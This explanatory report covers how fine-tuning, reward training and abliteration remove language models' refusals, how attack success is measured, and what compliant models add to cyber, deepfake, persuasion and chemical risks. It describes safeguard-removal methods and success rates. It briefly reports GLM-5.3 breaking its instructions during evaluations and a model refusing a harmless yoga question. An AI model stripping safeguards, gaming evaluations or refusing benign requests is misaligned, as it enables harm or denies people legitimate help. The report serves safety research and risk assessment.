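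However, ten hours of training works well for form and procedure, such as filling in commands correctly, but poorly for difficult knowledge and reasoning. Even the models that TrainExplorer trained scored only 31.8% on GPQA, about seven points above guessing, and 11.4% on competition mathematics. The developers' versions scored higher, at 36.2% and 29.2%, but still did poorly because all the models are small. A harmful purpose that depends on expert knowledge needs a stronger starting model, which is usually too large to train on a single cheap processor.

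### What a hosted service takes over

Hosted services let customers train models that are too large for their own computers. The best known is Tinker, from Thinking Machines Lab, which opened to everyone on 12 December 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Thinking Machines makes its Tinker AI fine-tuning service generally available* (2025). The customer writes a short program that runs on an ordinary computer, and Tinker does the training computation on its own machines.

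Reinforcement fine-tuning of a booking agent on Tinker would repeat four steps:

1. The customer's program presents a simulated caller, and Tinker runs the model to produce several attempts at the booking.
2. The customer's program scores the attempts with its own reward function.
3. Tinker calculates how the model's weights should change to make the better attempts more likely.
4. Tinker applies the change, and the program presents the next caller.

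Thinking Machines' *Tinker* describes a similar division of labour. The company spreads the training over many processors and handles hardware failures. The customer supplies the data or practice environment, the training logic and the tests of the finished model. Tinker uses low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Thinking Machines believes this works as well as full fine-tuning for many purposes.

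A coding agent can write much of the training code left to the customer. In its published instructions for agents that use Tinker, Thinking Machines tells them to decide how to measure success before training starts. It also warns that choosing the wrong value for one text-formatting setting "silently corrupts training", a mistake an amateur would miss. Baseten sells a similar training interface, and Dreadnode simplifies the job further by running the whole training loop on Tinker for customers who supply prompts and a reward function.

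Tinker's customers, unlike OpenAI's, can download the trained weights and run the model anywhere, so Thinking Machines can see the training but not what happens to the model afterwards. Customers also have a wide choice of models. Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* lists training prices from about $0.40 per million tokens (pieces of text, often a word or part of one) for a model with 21 billion parameters to $32 for Kimi-K3.1-Pro, which has 2.8 trillion.

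These prices haven't been falling. In January 2026, Sundial listed Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, at $0.40 per million tokens both for training and for generating text. By November, Thinking Machines was charging $0.44 for training and $0.60 for generating text. Customers get better models for their money over time, but the same model on the same service became more expensive. They also pay for convenience. In *Tinker Model Pricing*, Huynh (2026), who writes for a company that rents out processors, estimates that small models cost two to four times as much to train on Tinker as on rented processors.

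### What a harmless agent costs

Suppose a clinic wants an agent that books appointments by text message. It trains Qwen3-8B on Tinker through 10,000 practice conversations with a simulated patient. In each one the model reads 8,000 tokens in total, because it rereads the conversation before every reply, and writes 500. Training then covers the 2,000 tokens of the finished conversation. At the November prices of $0.195 per million tokens for reading, $0.60 for writing and $0.44 for training, the cost is

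10,000 × (8,000 × 0.195 + 500 × 0.60 + 2,000 × 0.44) / 1,000,000 = $27.40

The clinic then handles 1,000 conversations a month, and staff take over one in ten, spending five minutes on each. The working hours in this table are assumptions meant to show rough proportions.

| Cost | What it covers | Rough amount | How far it has fallen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Training on Tinker, and a coding agent to run it | $27 and a few dollars in agent fees, once | Most, since the clinic needs neither an engineer nor its own machines |
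| Data | 200 practice cases from old bookings, without patients' details | 10 hours, once | A lot for public data, little for private records |
| Environment building | A simulated patient and calendar | 15 hours and $19 to run them, once | Partly, since an agent can write the code but staff must check that it resembles the clinic |
| Evaluation | 100 trial conversations with staff playing patients | 17 hours, once | **Little** |
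| Operation | Model fees, and staff for the bookings the agent can't finish | $2 and 8 hours a month | **Least** |

Environment building is the hardest row to judge, because automation has made real progress in one part of it. Gao, Yu and colleagues built a system that turned 547 candidate tasks, mostly from research papers, into 281 working training environments. Each environment relied on an existing dataset and a repeatable way to score answers, and the system discarded tasks that a judge model judged inconsistently. Nobody has published a dataset of how this clinic's patients ask to move an appointment, so its staff would have to describe that themselves.

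Evaluation has stayed expensive because a test is of little use if the agent could have trained on it, and because someone who knows the work has to read the results. The cost of operation has hardly changed. If Thinking Machines made Tinker free, the clinic would save about $46 once and $2 a month, but its staff would still spend about 100 hours a year finishing bookings that the agent could not.

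## How fine-tuning removes a model's refusals

The clinic in that example never encounters refusals, because no developer trains a model to decline appointments. Someone adapting the same model for fraud would encounter them early, but fine-tuning removes them easily. A user can remove them deliberately by training on a few harmful examples, or by using a reward with no example answers, and honest customers sometimes remove them by accident.

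### Ten examples in 2023

Much of the later work starts from an experiment by Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), reported in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on ten harmful requests paired with harmful answers. Customers could train GPT-3.5 Turbo only through OpenAI's hosted service, while Llama-2-7b-Chat is an open-weight model from Meta. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than $0.20.

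The researchers then gave each model 330 other harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta's and OpenAI's rules prohibit. GPT-4 rated every response for harmfulness from 1 to 5, and a request counted as answered only if the response was rated 5. Fine-tuning on ten examples raised the share of requests answered from 1.8% to 88.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 50% for Llama 2. With fifty examples, Llama 2 reached 80%. Researchers now usually call this share, as counted by each study's own judge, the attack success rate.

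None of the 330 requests had appeared in the training data, so the models had not just memorised the ten answers they were trained on. Ten examples are also far too few to teach a model how to write malware. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a policy brief by members of the same team, concludes that the training removed the guardrails and exposed behaviour the models already had. The developers had used thousands or even millions of examples to build those guardrails.

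Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened refusals, but by less. Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned both models on popular public collections of ordinary instructions and helpful answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses rose from about 5% to 32% with one collection and to 24% with another. Llama 2's rose from near zero to between 12% and 19%. In every case, the models complied more often with requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than with other kinds of harmful requests, possibly because the developers had included fewer such requests in the original safety training.

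Later studies found similar results on newer commercial models. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy and colleagues, 2025) found that fine-tuned models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would comply fully with serious criminal requests, and that newer models seemed more vulnerable than older ones. *No, of Course I Can!* (Kazdan, Puri and colleagues, 2026) reported an attack that succeeded 57% of the time on GPT-4o and 72% of the time on Claude Haiku. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged the weakness.

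GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 2, GPT-4o and the version of Claude Haiku in that study are all obsolete now, and OpenAI is closing the self-serve training that made the twenty-cent experiment possible. We can therefore infer little from the exact percentages about what a customer could do to a commercial model today. The explanation for them remains more relevant, because it concerns how developers train refusals.

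### Refusal training mostly changes how an answer begins

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it, so the first few words strongly influence the rest. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) examined how two models with refusal training replied to harmful requests. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and Google's Gemma 7B opened with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time.

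They then took the base versions of the same models, which had no refusal training, and made their answers begin with an opening of this kind. With the most effective wording, the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama 2 and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. This makes sense, since the base models had learned from ordinary writing that text starting with an apology for not helping rarely goes on to help. A model can therefore look almost perfectly safe in testing even when training has taught it little more than how to begin a refusal.

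Current training does seem to take this shortcut. Qi, Panda and colleagues fed harmful answers, token by token, to a base model and to the version with refusal training, and compared the two models' predictions for each next token. The predictions differed greatly over the first few tokens and only slightly after that. Once a harmful answer was past its opening, the version with refusal training was much more likely to continue it, and the share of harmful answers rose from near zero to more than half.

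The researchers attribute this to the usual training methods, neither of which gives the model much practice at stopping partway through a harmful answer. People who write example answers don't start explaining something dangerous and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own answers, and once it reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never gets far enough into a harmful answer to be penalized for one.

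Fine-tuning can quickly undo such a shallow change. When the same researchers trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on a hundred harmful examples, the attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two weight updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The model's predictions changed most at the start of the answer, where refusal training had also changed them most.

Refusals don't have to be this shallow. Qi, Panda and colleagues deepened them by training on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into a refusal. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes safety training in stages. Well into the answer, this training suppressed harmful text 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method, averaged over three models. Both changes helped against attacks that control how an answer begins, but resisting someone who can keep training the weights is much harder.

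### A separate internal signal for refusing

Studies of models' internals also suggest that refusing is a fairly small and separate part of what a model does. As a model processes a request, it represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. A direction is a pattern of change across those numbers. Researchers often find that a direction corresponds to a recognisable concept, such as humour or the language of the text.

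Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found such a direction in each of 13 open-weight chat models, which ranged from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. When they suppressed it, the models stopped refusing most harmful requests, and when they strengthened it, the models refused harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the benefits of yoga because the information could be "dangerous and potentially harmful". Together, these results show that the direction helps cause refusals and doesn't merely accompany them. Suppressing it also had little effect on the models' other abilities, which suggests that refusal isn't closely tied to what the models know.

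The claim that a single direction governs refusal now looks too simple. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and found a distinct direction for each. Refusals on safety grounds resembled one another more than they resembled refusals where the model lacked an ability or the request was unclear. But steering a model along any of these directions had much the same effect on how often it refused, so the practical finding still holds. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in different languages, Wollschläger and colleagues found whole families of directions that can control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues found that a model represents the harmfulness of a request separately from refusal. A model may therefore represent a request as harmful and still answer it.

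This helps explain why removing refusals takes so much less training than adding an ability. The model already contains the knowledge needed to answer, and it can often detect that the request is harmful. The training only has to stop that detection from leading to a refusal.

### When a reward replaces the examples

A malicious user who trains a model on examples needs harmful answers for it to copy. Ten answers are not many, but the user has to write them or get them from a model that already complies with harmful requests.

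Reinforcement fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals without example answers to harmful requests. The user supplies only the requests, and GRPO trains the model on its own attempts to answer them, using a judge that scores compliant answers higher.

In *HarmRLVR*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained five open-weight models on 64 harmful requests without supplying answers. The models had seven or eight billion parameters and came from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. On two other collections, with 820 requests in total, the average attack success rate was 96.01%, and no model scored below 89% on either collection. Training the same models on the same 64 requests with harmful answers supplied gave an average of about 85%, recalculated from the published scores. Training on only ten requests without answers brought one of the Llama models to 89%.

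The DeepSeek model, one of the five, had no dedicated safety training and answered between a quarter and a third of the harmful requests before anyone altered it. The other four initially answered 10% or less.

Models trained on harmful answers often kept their disclaimers or avoided the point while appearing to comply, whereas models trained with a reward treated harmful requests as routine questions. Refusals were hardest to remove from Qwen3-8B, which reasons in writing before it answers. Liu and colleagues think this reasoning still gave some protection after the training.

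Reward training left the models' general ability mostly intact. On ordinary tests of classification and arithmetic, three of the five models did slightly better afterward and one did a good deal better. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B, whose average accuracy fell from 81.0% to 75.3%. Training on example answers did more damage to the two Llama models, which fell to 66% and 67%. A likely reason is that a model learning from its own attempts doesn't have to imitate somebody else's writing, so its output changes less.

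Four months later, Russinovich, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *GRP-Obliteration*, cut the training material to a single request. Their team at Microsoft used one fairly mild request, again without an answer, on 15 open-weight models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. They compared methods with an overall score:

overall score = attack success rate × ability kept

"Ability kept" is the altered model's performance on six ordinary tests divided by the original model's. Multiplying by this ratio prevents a method from scoring well if it removes refusals but badly damages the model. A model that answered every harmful request but had lost half its ability would score only 0.5.

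Training on the single request produced an average overall score of 79%, compared with 81% with a larger set. Two earlier methods that alter the model directly averaged 69% and 58%, although the second worked on fewer of the models. The models that Russinovich and colleagues trained typically stayed within a few percent of their original ability.

The effect also spread far beyond the subject of the training request. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B at first answered 13% of the requests in Sorry-Bench, a test with 44 categories of request that models often decline. After training on the one request, it answered 93% overall and at least 60% in every category. One mild request probably couldn't have taught the model anything about the other 43 categories, so it seems more likely that the training weakened something that all kinds of refusal depend on.

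The same team also trained a safety-tuned version of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, with sexual content as the target. The share of such requests that produced harmful images rose from 56% to nearly 90%. Violent and disturbing images increased less, and less consistently. The researchers suggest that a language model already has broad knowledge that its refusals keep it from using, whereas an image model may never have learned some harmful content properly, so removing its restraint doesn't enable it to produce that content. If they are right, removing a language model's refusals also won't enable it to help with harmful tasks it lacks the knowledge for.

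One of their findings fits less well with the idea that training changes only the link to the reply. They had Google's Gemma-3-12B rate the harmfulness of 100 requests from 0 to 9, before and after training on the single request. The average rating fell from 7.97 to 5.96, and 93 of the 100 requests got a lower rating. The model still rated the typical request as more harmful than not, but this form of training seems to have changed its assessment of requests as well as its willingness to answer them.

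Deliberate removal may also be hard to reverse. Liu and colleagues tried to repair one of their altered Llama models with the same method and the same 64 requests, but rewarding refusals. The attack success rate barely changed, from 96.9% to 96.5%, while the model's accuracy on ordinary tests fell from 81% to 53%. The same repair had worked well on the DeepSeek model, which had never had safety training. The repair may have failed on the Llama model because it hardly ever refused, so the training had few refusals to reinforce.

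Despite the results of its experiment, Microsoft wrote in its summary for security teams that refusals meaningfully reduce harmful output in many real deployments. Both can be true because most people who use a model never alter its weights.

### Refusals lost by accident

A company that fine-tunes a model for customer service may remove its refusals without meaning to or noticing. Qi, Zeng and colleagues gave the example of a chatbot for high-school students whose makers trust the original model's safeguards and don't test them again after fine-tuning. Some 2026 studies find that this accidental loss can be severe, while others find almost no effect.

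In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on just 100 ordinary instructions with helpful answers, and its attack success rate rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. Qwen2.5-7B's rate rose from 7.3% to 63.6%. Extra safety training beforehand didn't prevent this. Llama models that had first learned to refuse every test request still ended with rates between 60% and 86%.

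In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found no such effect with ordinary data. They fine-tuned three models with three to eight billion parameters on a similar collection of harmless instructions. After fine-tuning, each model's responses to one set of harmful requests averaged between 1.00 and 1.13 on a harmfulness scale from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5. Averages on two other sets were somewhat higher, but all were below 1.7.

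The training method probably explains much of this difference. The large losses that Guo and colleagues found came from updating all of the model's weights, which also damaged the model more generally. Llama's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 69% to 55%. When they instead used low-rank adaptation, the lighter method that Tinker uses, the same 100 examples left the attack success rate at 2.4% and the MMLU score almost unchanged. Wang and colleagues also found little effect in an experiment that used low-rank adaptation on Llama-3.1-8B with 100 harmless examples. The average harm rating was 1.00 after training, compared with 1.01 before.

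Low-rank adaptation, the lighter method, still carries risk. When Guo and colleagues used it with 5,000 examples, the rate rose to 44.8% for Llama, but only to 9.1% for Qwen. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that low-rank training on school arithmetic problems substantially weakened refusals in two small models, though less than harmful data did. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) extends the finding to models that work with sound. A customer who trains lightly on a small amount of data may therefore leave the model's refusals intact, but can't safely assume so.

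Researchers still disagree about why fine-tuning removes refusals. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several proposed explanations, including shallow refusals, the small number of weights that safety depends on, a tendency for models to revert towards what they learned in their original training, and features of the new data. Guo and colleagues tested a popular theory about the new data, that the damage comes from a minority of harmless examples that happen to conflict with safety training. Choosing the examples that conflicted least reduced the damage in most cases, but the attack success rate still exceeded 52% every time, so the choice of examples is only part of the explanation.

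Their explanation fits well with the work on internal signals. In a Llama model that had lost its refusals, the signal for refusing a harmful request still grew as the request passed through the model's layers, but the signal for complying had become stronger. Replacing the activity in the final layer with that of the model before fine-tuning restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing.

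The refusals were easy to restore, as expected if they are still there underneath. Ten examples of refusals brought the attack success rate back to 0% after training on 100 harmless examples, and fifty were enough after training on 5,000. The repair in *HarmRLVR* failed, but the comparison isn't clean, because Guo and colleagues repaired accidental damage with example answers, while Liu and colleagues tried to repair deliberate damage with rewards. Still, an honest company that discovers the problem can probably fix it with a small number of examples.

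A team that adapts a model can only restore lost refusals if it first discovers that they are gone. Microsoft advises teams to run safety tests alongside the usual ability tests whenever they adapt a model. Checking that the training data looks harmless isn't enough. Wang and colleagues built a dataset in which an automatic filter flagged no example as harmful, yet training on it raised three models' average harm ratings to between 1.9 and 2.8 across the tests. They argue that the risk depends on how training changes the model's behaviour as well as on what the data contains.

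Fine-tuning that accidentally removes a model's refusals can still enable misuse. A company's customers may find that its booking agent will also help them with harmful tasks. If the company publishes the model, it adds to the compliant models that other people can download without doing any training.

### What an attack success rate counts

All of these results rest on somebody's definition of a successful attack, and the definitions differ a good deal.

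| Study | Size of the models | Judge | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qi, Zeng and colleagues | 7 billion parameters for Llama 2, undisclosed for GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | The highest of five harm ratings |
| Liu and colleagues | 7 to 8 billion | GPT-4o-mini | The highest of five harm ratings |
| Russinovich and colleagues | 7 to 20 billion | The standard judge for each of five tests | A harmful response under that test's own rules |
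| Guo and colleagues | 7 to 8 billion | GPT-4o mini | An answer that the judge labelled unsafe |
| Wang and colleagues | 3 to 8 billion | A list of refusal phrases, with a separate model for harm ratings | An answer that contained no refusal phrase |

Looking for refusal phrases is the weakest of these measures. Arditi and colleagues point out that it can detect a stock refusal, but an answer without one may be incoherent or harmless. Wang and colleagues reported both how many answers lacked refusal phrases and how harmful the answers were. In one experiment with their special dataset, 94% of the answers contained no refusal phrase, yet the average harm rating was only 2.47 out of 5. They advise reading the two figures together.

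An invented example shows how widely success rates for the same model can differ between measures. Suppose an altered model receives 100 harmful requests and refuses ten. Of the other 90 answers, 20 miss the point, 40 are on the subject but vague, and 30 are detailed and direct. An expert would find 12 of those 30 correct. Counting refusal phrases gives a success rate of 90%, counting only answers with the top harm rating gives 30%, and counting only answers that would work gives 12%.

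The choice of test also matters. After training on a single request, GPT-OSS-20B answered 93% of the requests in Sorry-Bench but scored only 46% on StrongREJECT, a test designed to avoid giving credit for empty answers. Training on a larger set of requests raised the StrongREJECT score to 61% but left the Sorry-Bench score about the same, at 91%. The two tests therefore lead to different conclusions about how completely training removed the refusals, and even about which training worked better.

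Scores can also depend on the general instructions given to a model before each request. After Arditi and colleagues altered Llama-2 7B, its attack success rate was 22.6% with Meta's standard safety instructions and 79.9% without them. For a Qwen model of the same size, the rate was 79.2% with instructions and 74.8% without. The higher figure is usually the relevant one for an open-weight model, since whoever runs the model chooses its instructions.

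Most of the judges were language models. Liu and colleagues checked theirs against human ratings and found strong agreement, and Qi, Zeng and colleagues also compared theirs with human raters. These checks give some assurance that the judges can recognise compliance, but much less that they can assess the quality of an answer. This is a particular concern where a judge model also supplied the reward during training, because the trained model may have learned to score well without giving better answers. Liu and colleagues used different models for the training judge and the final judge, which rules out the simplest form of this problem, where one model supplies both the reward and the final score. But both judges scored answers on whether they seemed harmful and responsive, so both could easily give high scores to answers that were confident but wrong.

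Retained ability bears only indirectly on misuse risk. The tests that Liu, Russinovich and their colleagues used cover skills such as school arithmetic, general knowledge and following instructions. A good score shows that the training didn't break the model, but not that the model can plan an intrusion or troubleshoot a laboratory procedure, which the original model may not have been able to do either. The small models in PostTrainBench, for example, did poorly on graduate-level science even in their developers' own versions. Without refusals, a model like that will answer difficult chemistry questions as readily as easy ones, but will often get the difficult ones wrong.

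The reward experiments used small models, which limits how useful the models' answers are more than it limits the finding about refusals. Liu and colleagues say their method still needs to be tested on larger models and on closed ones. But Arditi and colleagues found the same kind of weakness at 72 billion parameters, and the commercial models that Murphy and Kazdan studied were among the more capable of their time. A bigger model is more likely to give correct answers, but there is little reason to expect its refusals to be harder to remove just because of its size.

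A success rate of 96% therefore means that the model attempted nearly every request and that another model rated the attempts as convincing. None of these studies tested whether the instructions in an answer worked. Researchers could test a fraudulent email on consenting volunteers, but nobody could responsibly test answers to the most dangerous requests.

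## From a compliant model to actual harm

A model without refusals will attempt almost anything. Whether the attempt works depends on the model's competence, and whether anybody gets hurt depends on what else the task requires. Researchers use the word uplift for the difference a tool makes to a person's chance of completing a harmful task:

uplift = chance of success with the tool − chance of success without it

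In a hypothetical example, 5 of every 100 would-be fraudsters can write a convincing letter from a foreign bank on their own, and 90 can with a compliant model, an uplift of 85 percentage points. But if only 4 of the 100 have an account that can receive stolen money, the uplift on the whole fraud can't exceed 4 points.

People often use "uplift" more loosely. In July 2026 the organisation Tech Against Terrorism published a test of 27 models on almost 2,500 prompts. According to Deutscher Präventionstag's *Extremist exploitation of AI is no longer hypothetical* (2026), about a third of the responses gave a would-be attacker "usable uplift", and open models stripped of their safety controls complied with almost every request. The test rated the models' answers, but measuring uplift in the sense above would require comparing people who had the answers with people who had only a search engine.

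### OpenAI's attempt to make its own model dangerous

Before releasing its two open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous somebody else could make them. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes the method, called malicious fine-tuning. OpenAI rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it refused hardly any, and also trained it to be more capable in biology and cybersecurity. In biology, it practised tasks related to creating threats and could browse the web. In cybersecurity, it practised capture-the-flag challenges, which involve breaking into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text.

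The resulting model still performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had placed below its "High" capability level in both fields. (In biology, High means roughly that a model could give a novice meaningful help with making a known threat.) gpt-oss may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models, but it didn't advance the frontier much. OpenAI says these results contributed to its decision to release gpt-oss.

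This test is more informative about harm than the experiments that only removed refusals, because the people who built the model did the training, and few attackers could match their skill or computing power. It also shows that removing refusals is much easier than making a model more capable. Microsoft's researchers later removed most of the smaller gpt-oss model's refusals with just one training request, but OpenAI's own experts couldn't train gpt-oss up to the level of o3.

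However, OpenAI compared models with other models, so it didn't measure how much gpt-oss would let a person do that they couldn't do before. OpenAI also set the High threshold itself, and it wanted to release the model. The biggest limitation is the test's age, because it put an upper limit on what determined training could get out of one open model in 2025, and attackers can now start from much better ones.

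### What stronger open models have changed

In August 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues tested it for Anthropic and found, in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (2026), that it could build exploits without help. Exploits are programs that take advantage of software flaws, for instance to take control of a computer.

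*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) compares GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from general release because it judged the model too dangerous. On ExploitBench, a test built on known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12%), and Mythos Preview produced 56. On 100 tasks taken from open-source projects, GLM-5.3 succeeded at 4% and Mythos Preview at 6%. GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, scored zero on those tasks, as did Claude Opus 4.6.

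A success rate of 12% is more useful to an attacker than it sounds. Attackers lose little when an attempt fails, and someone who couldn't have written an exploit can still run it to see whether it works. If each attempt had an independent 12% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be 1 − 0.88<sup>10</sup> = 72%. The true figure is probably lower, because successes tend to cluster on the easier flaws.

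Known flaws are also less useful to attackers than new ones, since users who have installed the latest update are usually safe from them. An attacker may need more than one flaw, too. Earlier in 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 turned browser flaws into exploits in only two of hundreds of attempts, and Anthropic pointed out that real harm would require a chain of several flaws to escape the browser's sandbox, the sealed-off area where it runs web pages.

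GLM-5.3 has somewhat exceeded both of these limits. Vonk describes how an Anthropic researcher had it work for a day on a local copy of a popular browser and gave it less than an hour of attention. It found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. The researcher was a professional who knew what to ask for and could recognise progress, so an amateur might have achieved less.

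Getting the models to comply was hardly an obstacle. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques, and Vonk puts the cost of removing them entirely at about $1,200, up from twenty cents in 2023 for a far less capable model. The older GLM-5.2 had so few safeguards that fine-tuning it to remove refusals adds little. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the nonprofit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks in its test.

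The model's competence came from training for a goal, but the developer did that training. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai added data and practice environments that rewarded the model for finding security flaws. Its skill at exploiting flaws rose more than the company had intended, and its ExploitBench score was more than double its predecessor's. Finding a flaw and exploiting it require much the same knowledge, so a reward meant to help defenders produced an ability that attackers can download. If the next open model already has this ability, attackers will not need to repeat OpenAI's difficult exercise with gpt-oss.

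Anthropic sells a competing closed model and has an interest in making open ones look risky. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had published an assessment twelve days earlier that also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber work. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes more mixed results from the security firm Irregular. The model completed some multi-stage attacks in Irregular's tests, but it also broke its instructions in separate evaluations. An operator who can't check the model's work would therefore sometimes believe it had succeeded when it hadn't.

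Defenders gain from the same ability. Fasano and colleagues report that the organisations Anthropic trusted with Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Z.ai says its own models have found over 2,400, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). But finding a flaw protects people only after somebody has fixed it and users have installed the fix, so attackers have some time to exploit it first.

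### Sexual deepfakes

A model's ability to produce exploits comes mostly from its developer's training, but users who make sexual deepfakes themselves do the training that makes the harm possible. An ordinary image model can't draw a particular private person because it wasn't trained on enough pictures of her. Fine-tuning it on photographs of her adds that ability. This fine-tuning often uses low-rank adaptation, which produces a small file of extra weights, and anyone who downloads the file can produce new images of her.

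In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Will Hawkins, Chris Russell and Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute found almost 35,000 deepfake models that anyone could download, mostly on a site called Civitai. The models had been downloaded nearly 15 million times since November 2022, and 96% of them targeted women, from world-famous celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. Making a model could take as little as 15 minutes on a home computer.

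The count comes from the files' public descriptions. Many of these indicated that the files were for sexual images, but the number of downloads doesn't show how many images people made or what they did with them. Still, this harm has the fewest obstacles left after training. The person who makes an image can see at once whether it is convincing, and then needs only somewhere to post it.

Removing the files has worked poorly. Civitai banned models of real people in 2025 under pressure from payment processors, and its users organised an archive. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found that they had moved over 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports that when the publication sent Hugging Face a list of such models, the company removed some and left others up. The nonprofit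 AI Forensics later found that people were using the site to compare and improve these tools as well as to store them, according to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*.

Training may matter less here in future, because image editors can already make similar pictures from an existing photograph and a single prompt. In 2025, though, this was the clearest case of ordinary people training models for a harmful purpose on a large scale.

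### Chatbots trained to persuade

Persuasion suits training with a reward because it is easy to score. Researchers ask people how far they agree with a political statement, have them talk to a chatbot, and ask again. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., *Science*, 2025) did this with about 77,000 participants, 19 language models and 707 political issues.

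In the most effective training method tested, a separate model learned to predict which replies would change people's minds, and the chatbot sent the best-rated of several candidate replies. Training for persuasion raised the chatbots' effect on opinion by up to 51%, and changing the prompt raised it by up to 27%. These are relative increases, so a chatbot that would otherwise move opinion by 6 points on a 100-point scale would move it by about 9 with a 51% increase. Using a bigger model or tailoring the arguments to each person made less difference. The training also made a small open-weight Llama model about as persuasive as GPT-4o, so the right reward can make up for much of a small model's disadvantage in persuasion.

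The researchers checked more than 466,000 of the chatbots' factual claims and found that the methods that made the chatbots more persuasive also made them less accurate. The persuasive versions worked largely by supplying a lot of information quickly, and some of it was wrong. Similarly, the medical models trained on rubrics gave more complete but less accurate answers. The persuasion score measured how far opinions moved, and a false claim can move them as effectively as a true one. A propagandist could tolerate such errors unless exposed falsehoods drove the audience away.

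The opinion figures come close to measuring uplift, since the study compared people who talked to different chatbots with people who talked to none. But the researchers paid the participants, and outside an experiment people can close the chat window. An influence campaign would first have to find people willing to discuss politics with a chatbot for several minutes, and training the chatbot with a better reward doesn't help with that. A shift on an opinion scale is also not the same as a changed vote.

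### A drug-discovery objective in reverse

Fabio Urbina and colleagues worked at a small company that used AI to search for new medicines. Their software proposed molecules and scored them, rewarding useful effects on the body and penalizing predicted toxicity. *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (2022) describes how, for a conference talk, they turned the penalty into a reward. In under six hours, the software proposed about 40,000 molecules that it scored as dangerously toxic. One was the nerve agent VX, as *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on estimating AI risks, also recounts.

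Reversing the objective took only a small change, as it had with the politeness score, and nothing in the software distinguished a search for medicines from a search for poisons.

A common and reasonable objection is that a design is not a weapon. Urbina and colleagues made none of the molecules. The scores were predictions, so some of the new molecules may be harmless and others impossible to make. An attacker would also need ingredients that governments control, the skill to handle them safely, and a way to expose other people to the product. VX is the most frightening molecule on the list, but its design is probably the least useful to an attacker, because chemists have known about VX since the 1950s and its structure is public.

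*Dark Speculation* describes a more worrying possibility, taken from the writer Holden Karnofsky, that AI could teach people who want to use a biological weapon how to make one. Few people now have both the knowledge and the desire. The 2022 exercise doesn't show whether AI could do this, because the people who ran it were already experts and stopped at the design.

### Thousands of models with their safeguards removed

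Anyone who wants a language model without refusals can usually find one that someone else has altered. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that Hugging Face held more than 6,500 models tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic" in July 2026. Abliteration is the popular name for suppressing the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues described, and Heretic is a tool that removes a model's safety training.

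The figure is a better measure of availability than of danger. Uploaders choose the tags themselves, so the figure leaves out altered models without them. It also counts a tiny model that can't write working code the same as a version of GLM-5.3, and it often counts one altered model several times because people upload it in formats for different computers. A small number of strong models probably account for most of the added risk.

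Hugging Face prohibits models designed to break into systems or generate malicious code. In early October it took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive cyber work, but Stokel-Walker found others with similar descriptions still available in November. The company didn't explain why it treated them differently. The rule is hard to apply partly because it depends on what a model is designed for, and removing a model's refusals doesn't show what somebody intends to do with it.

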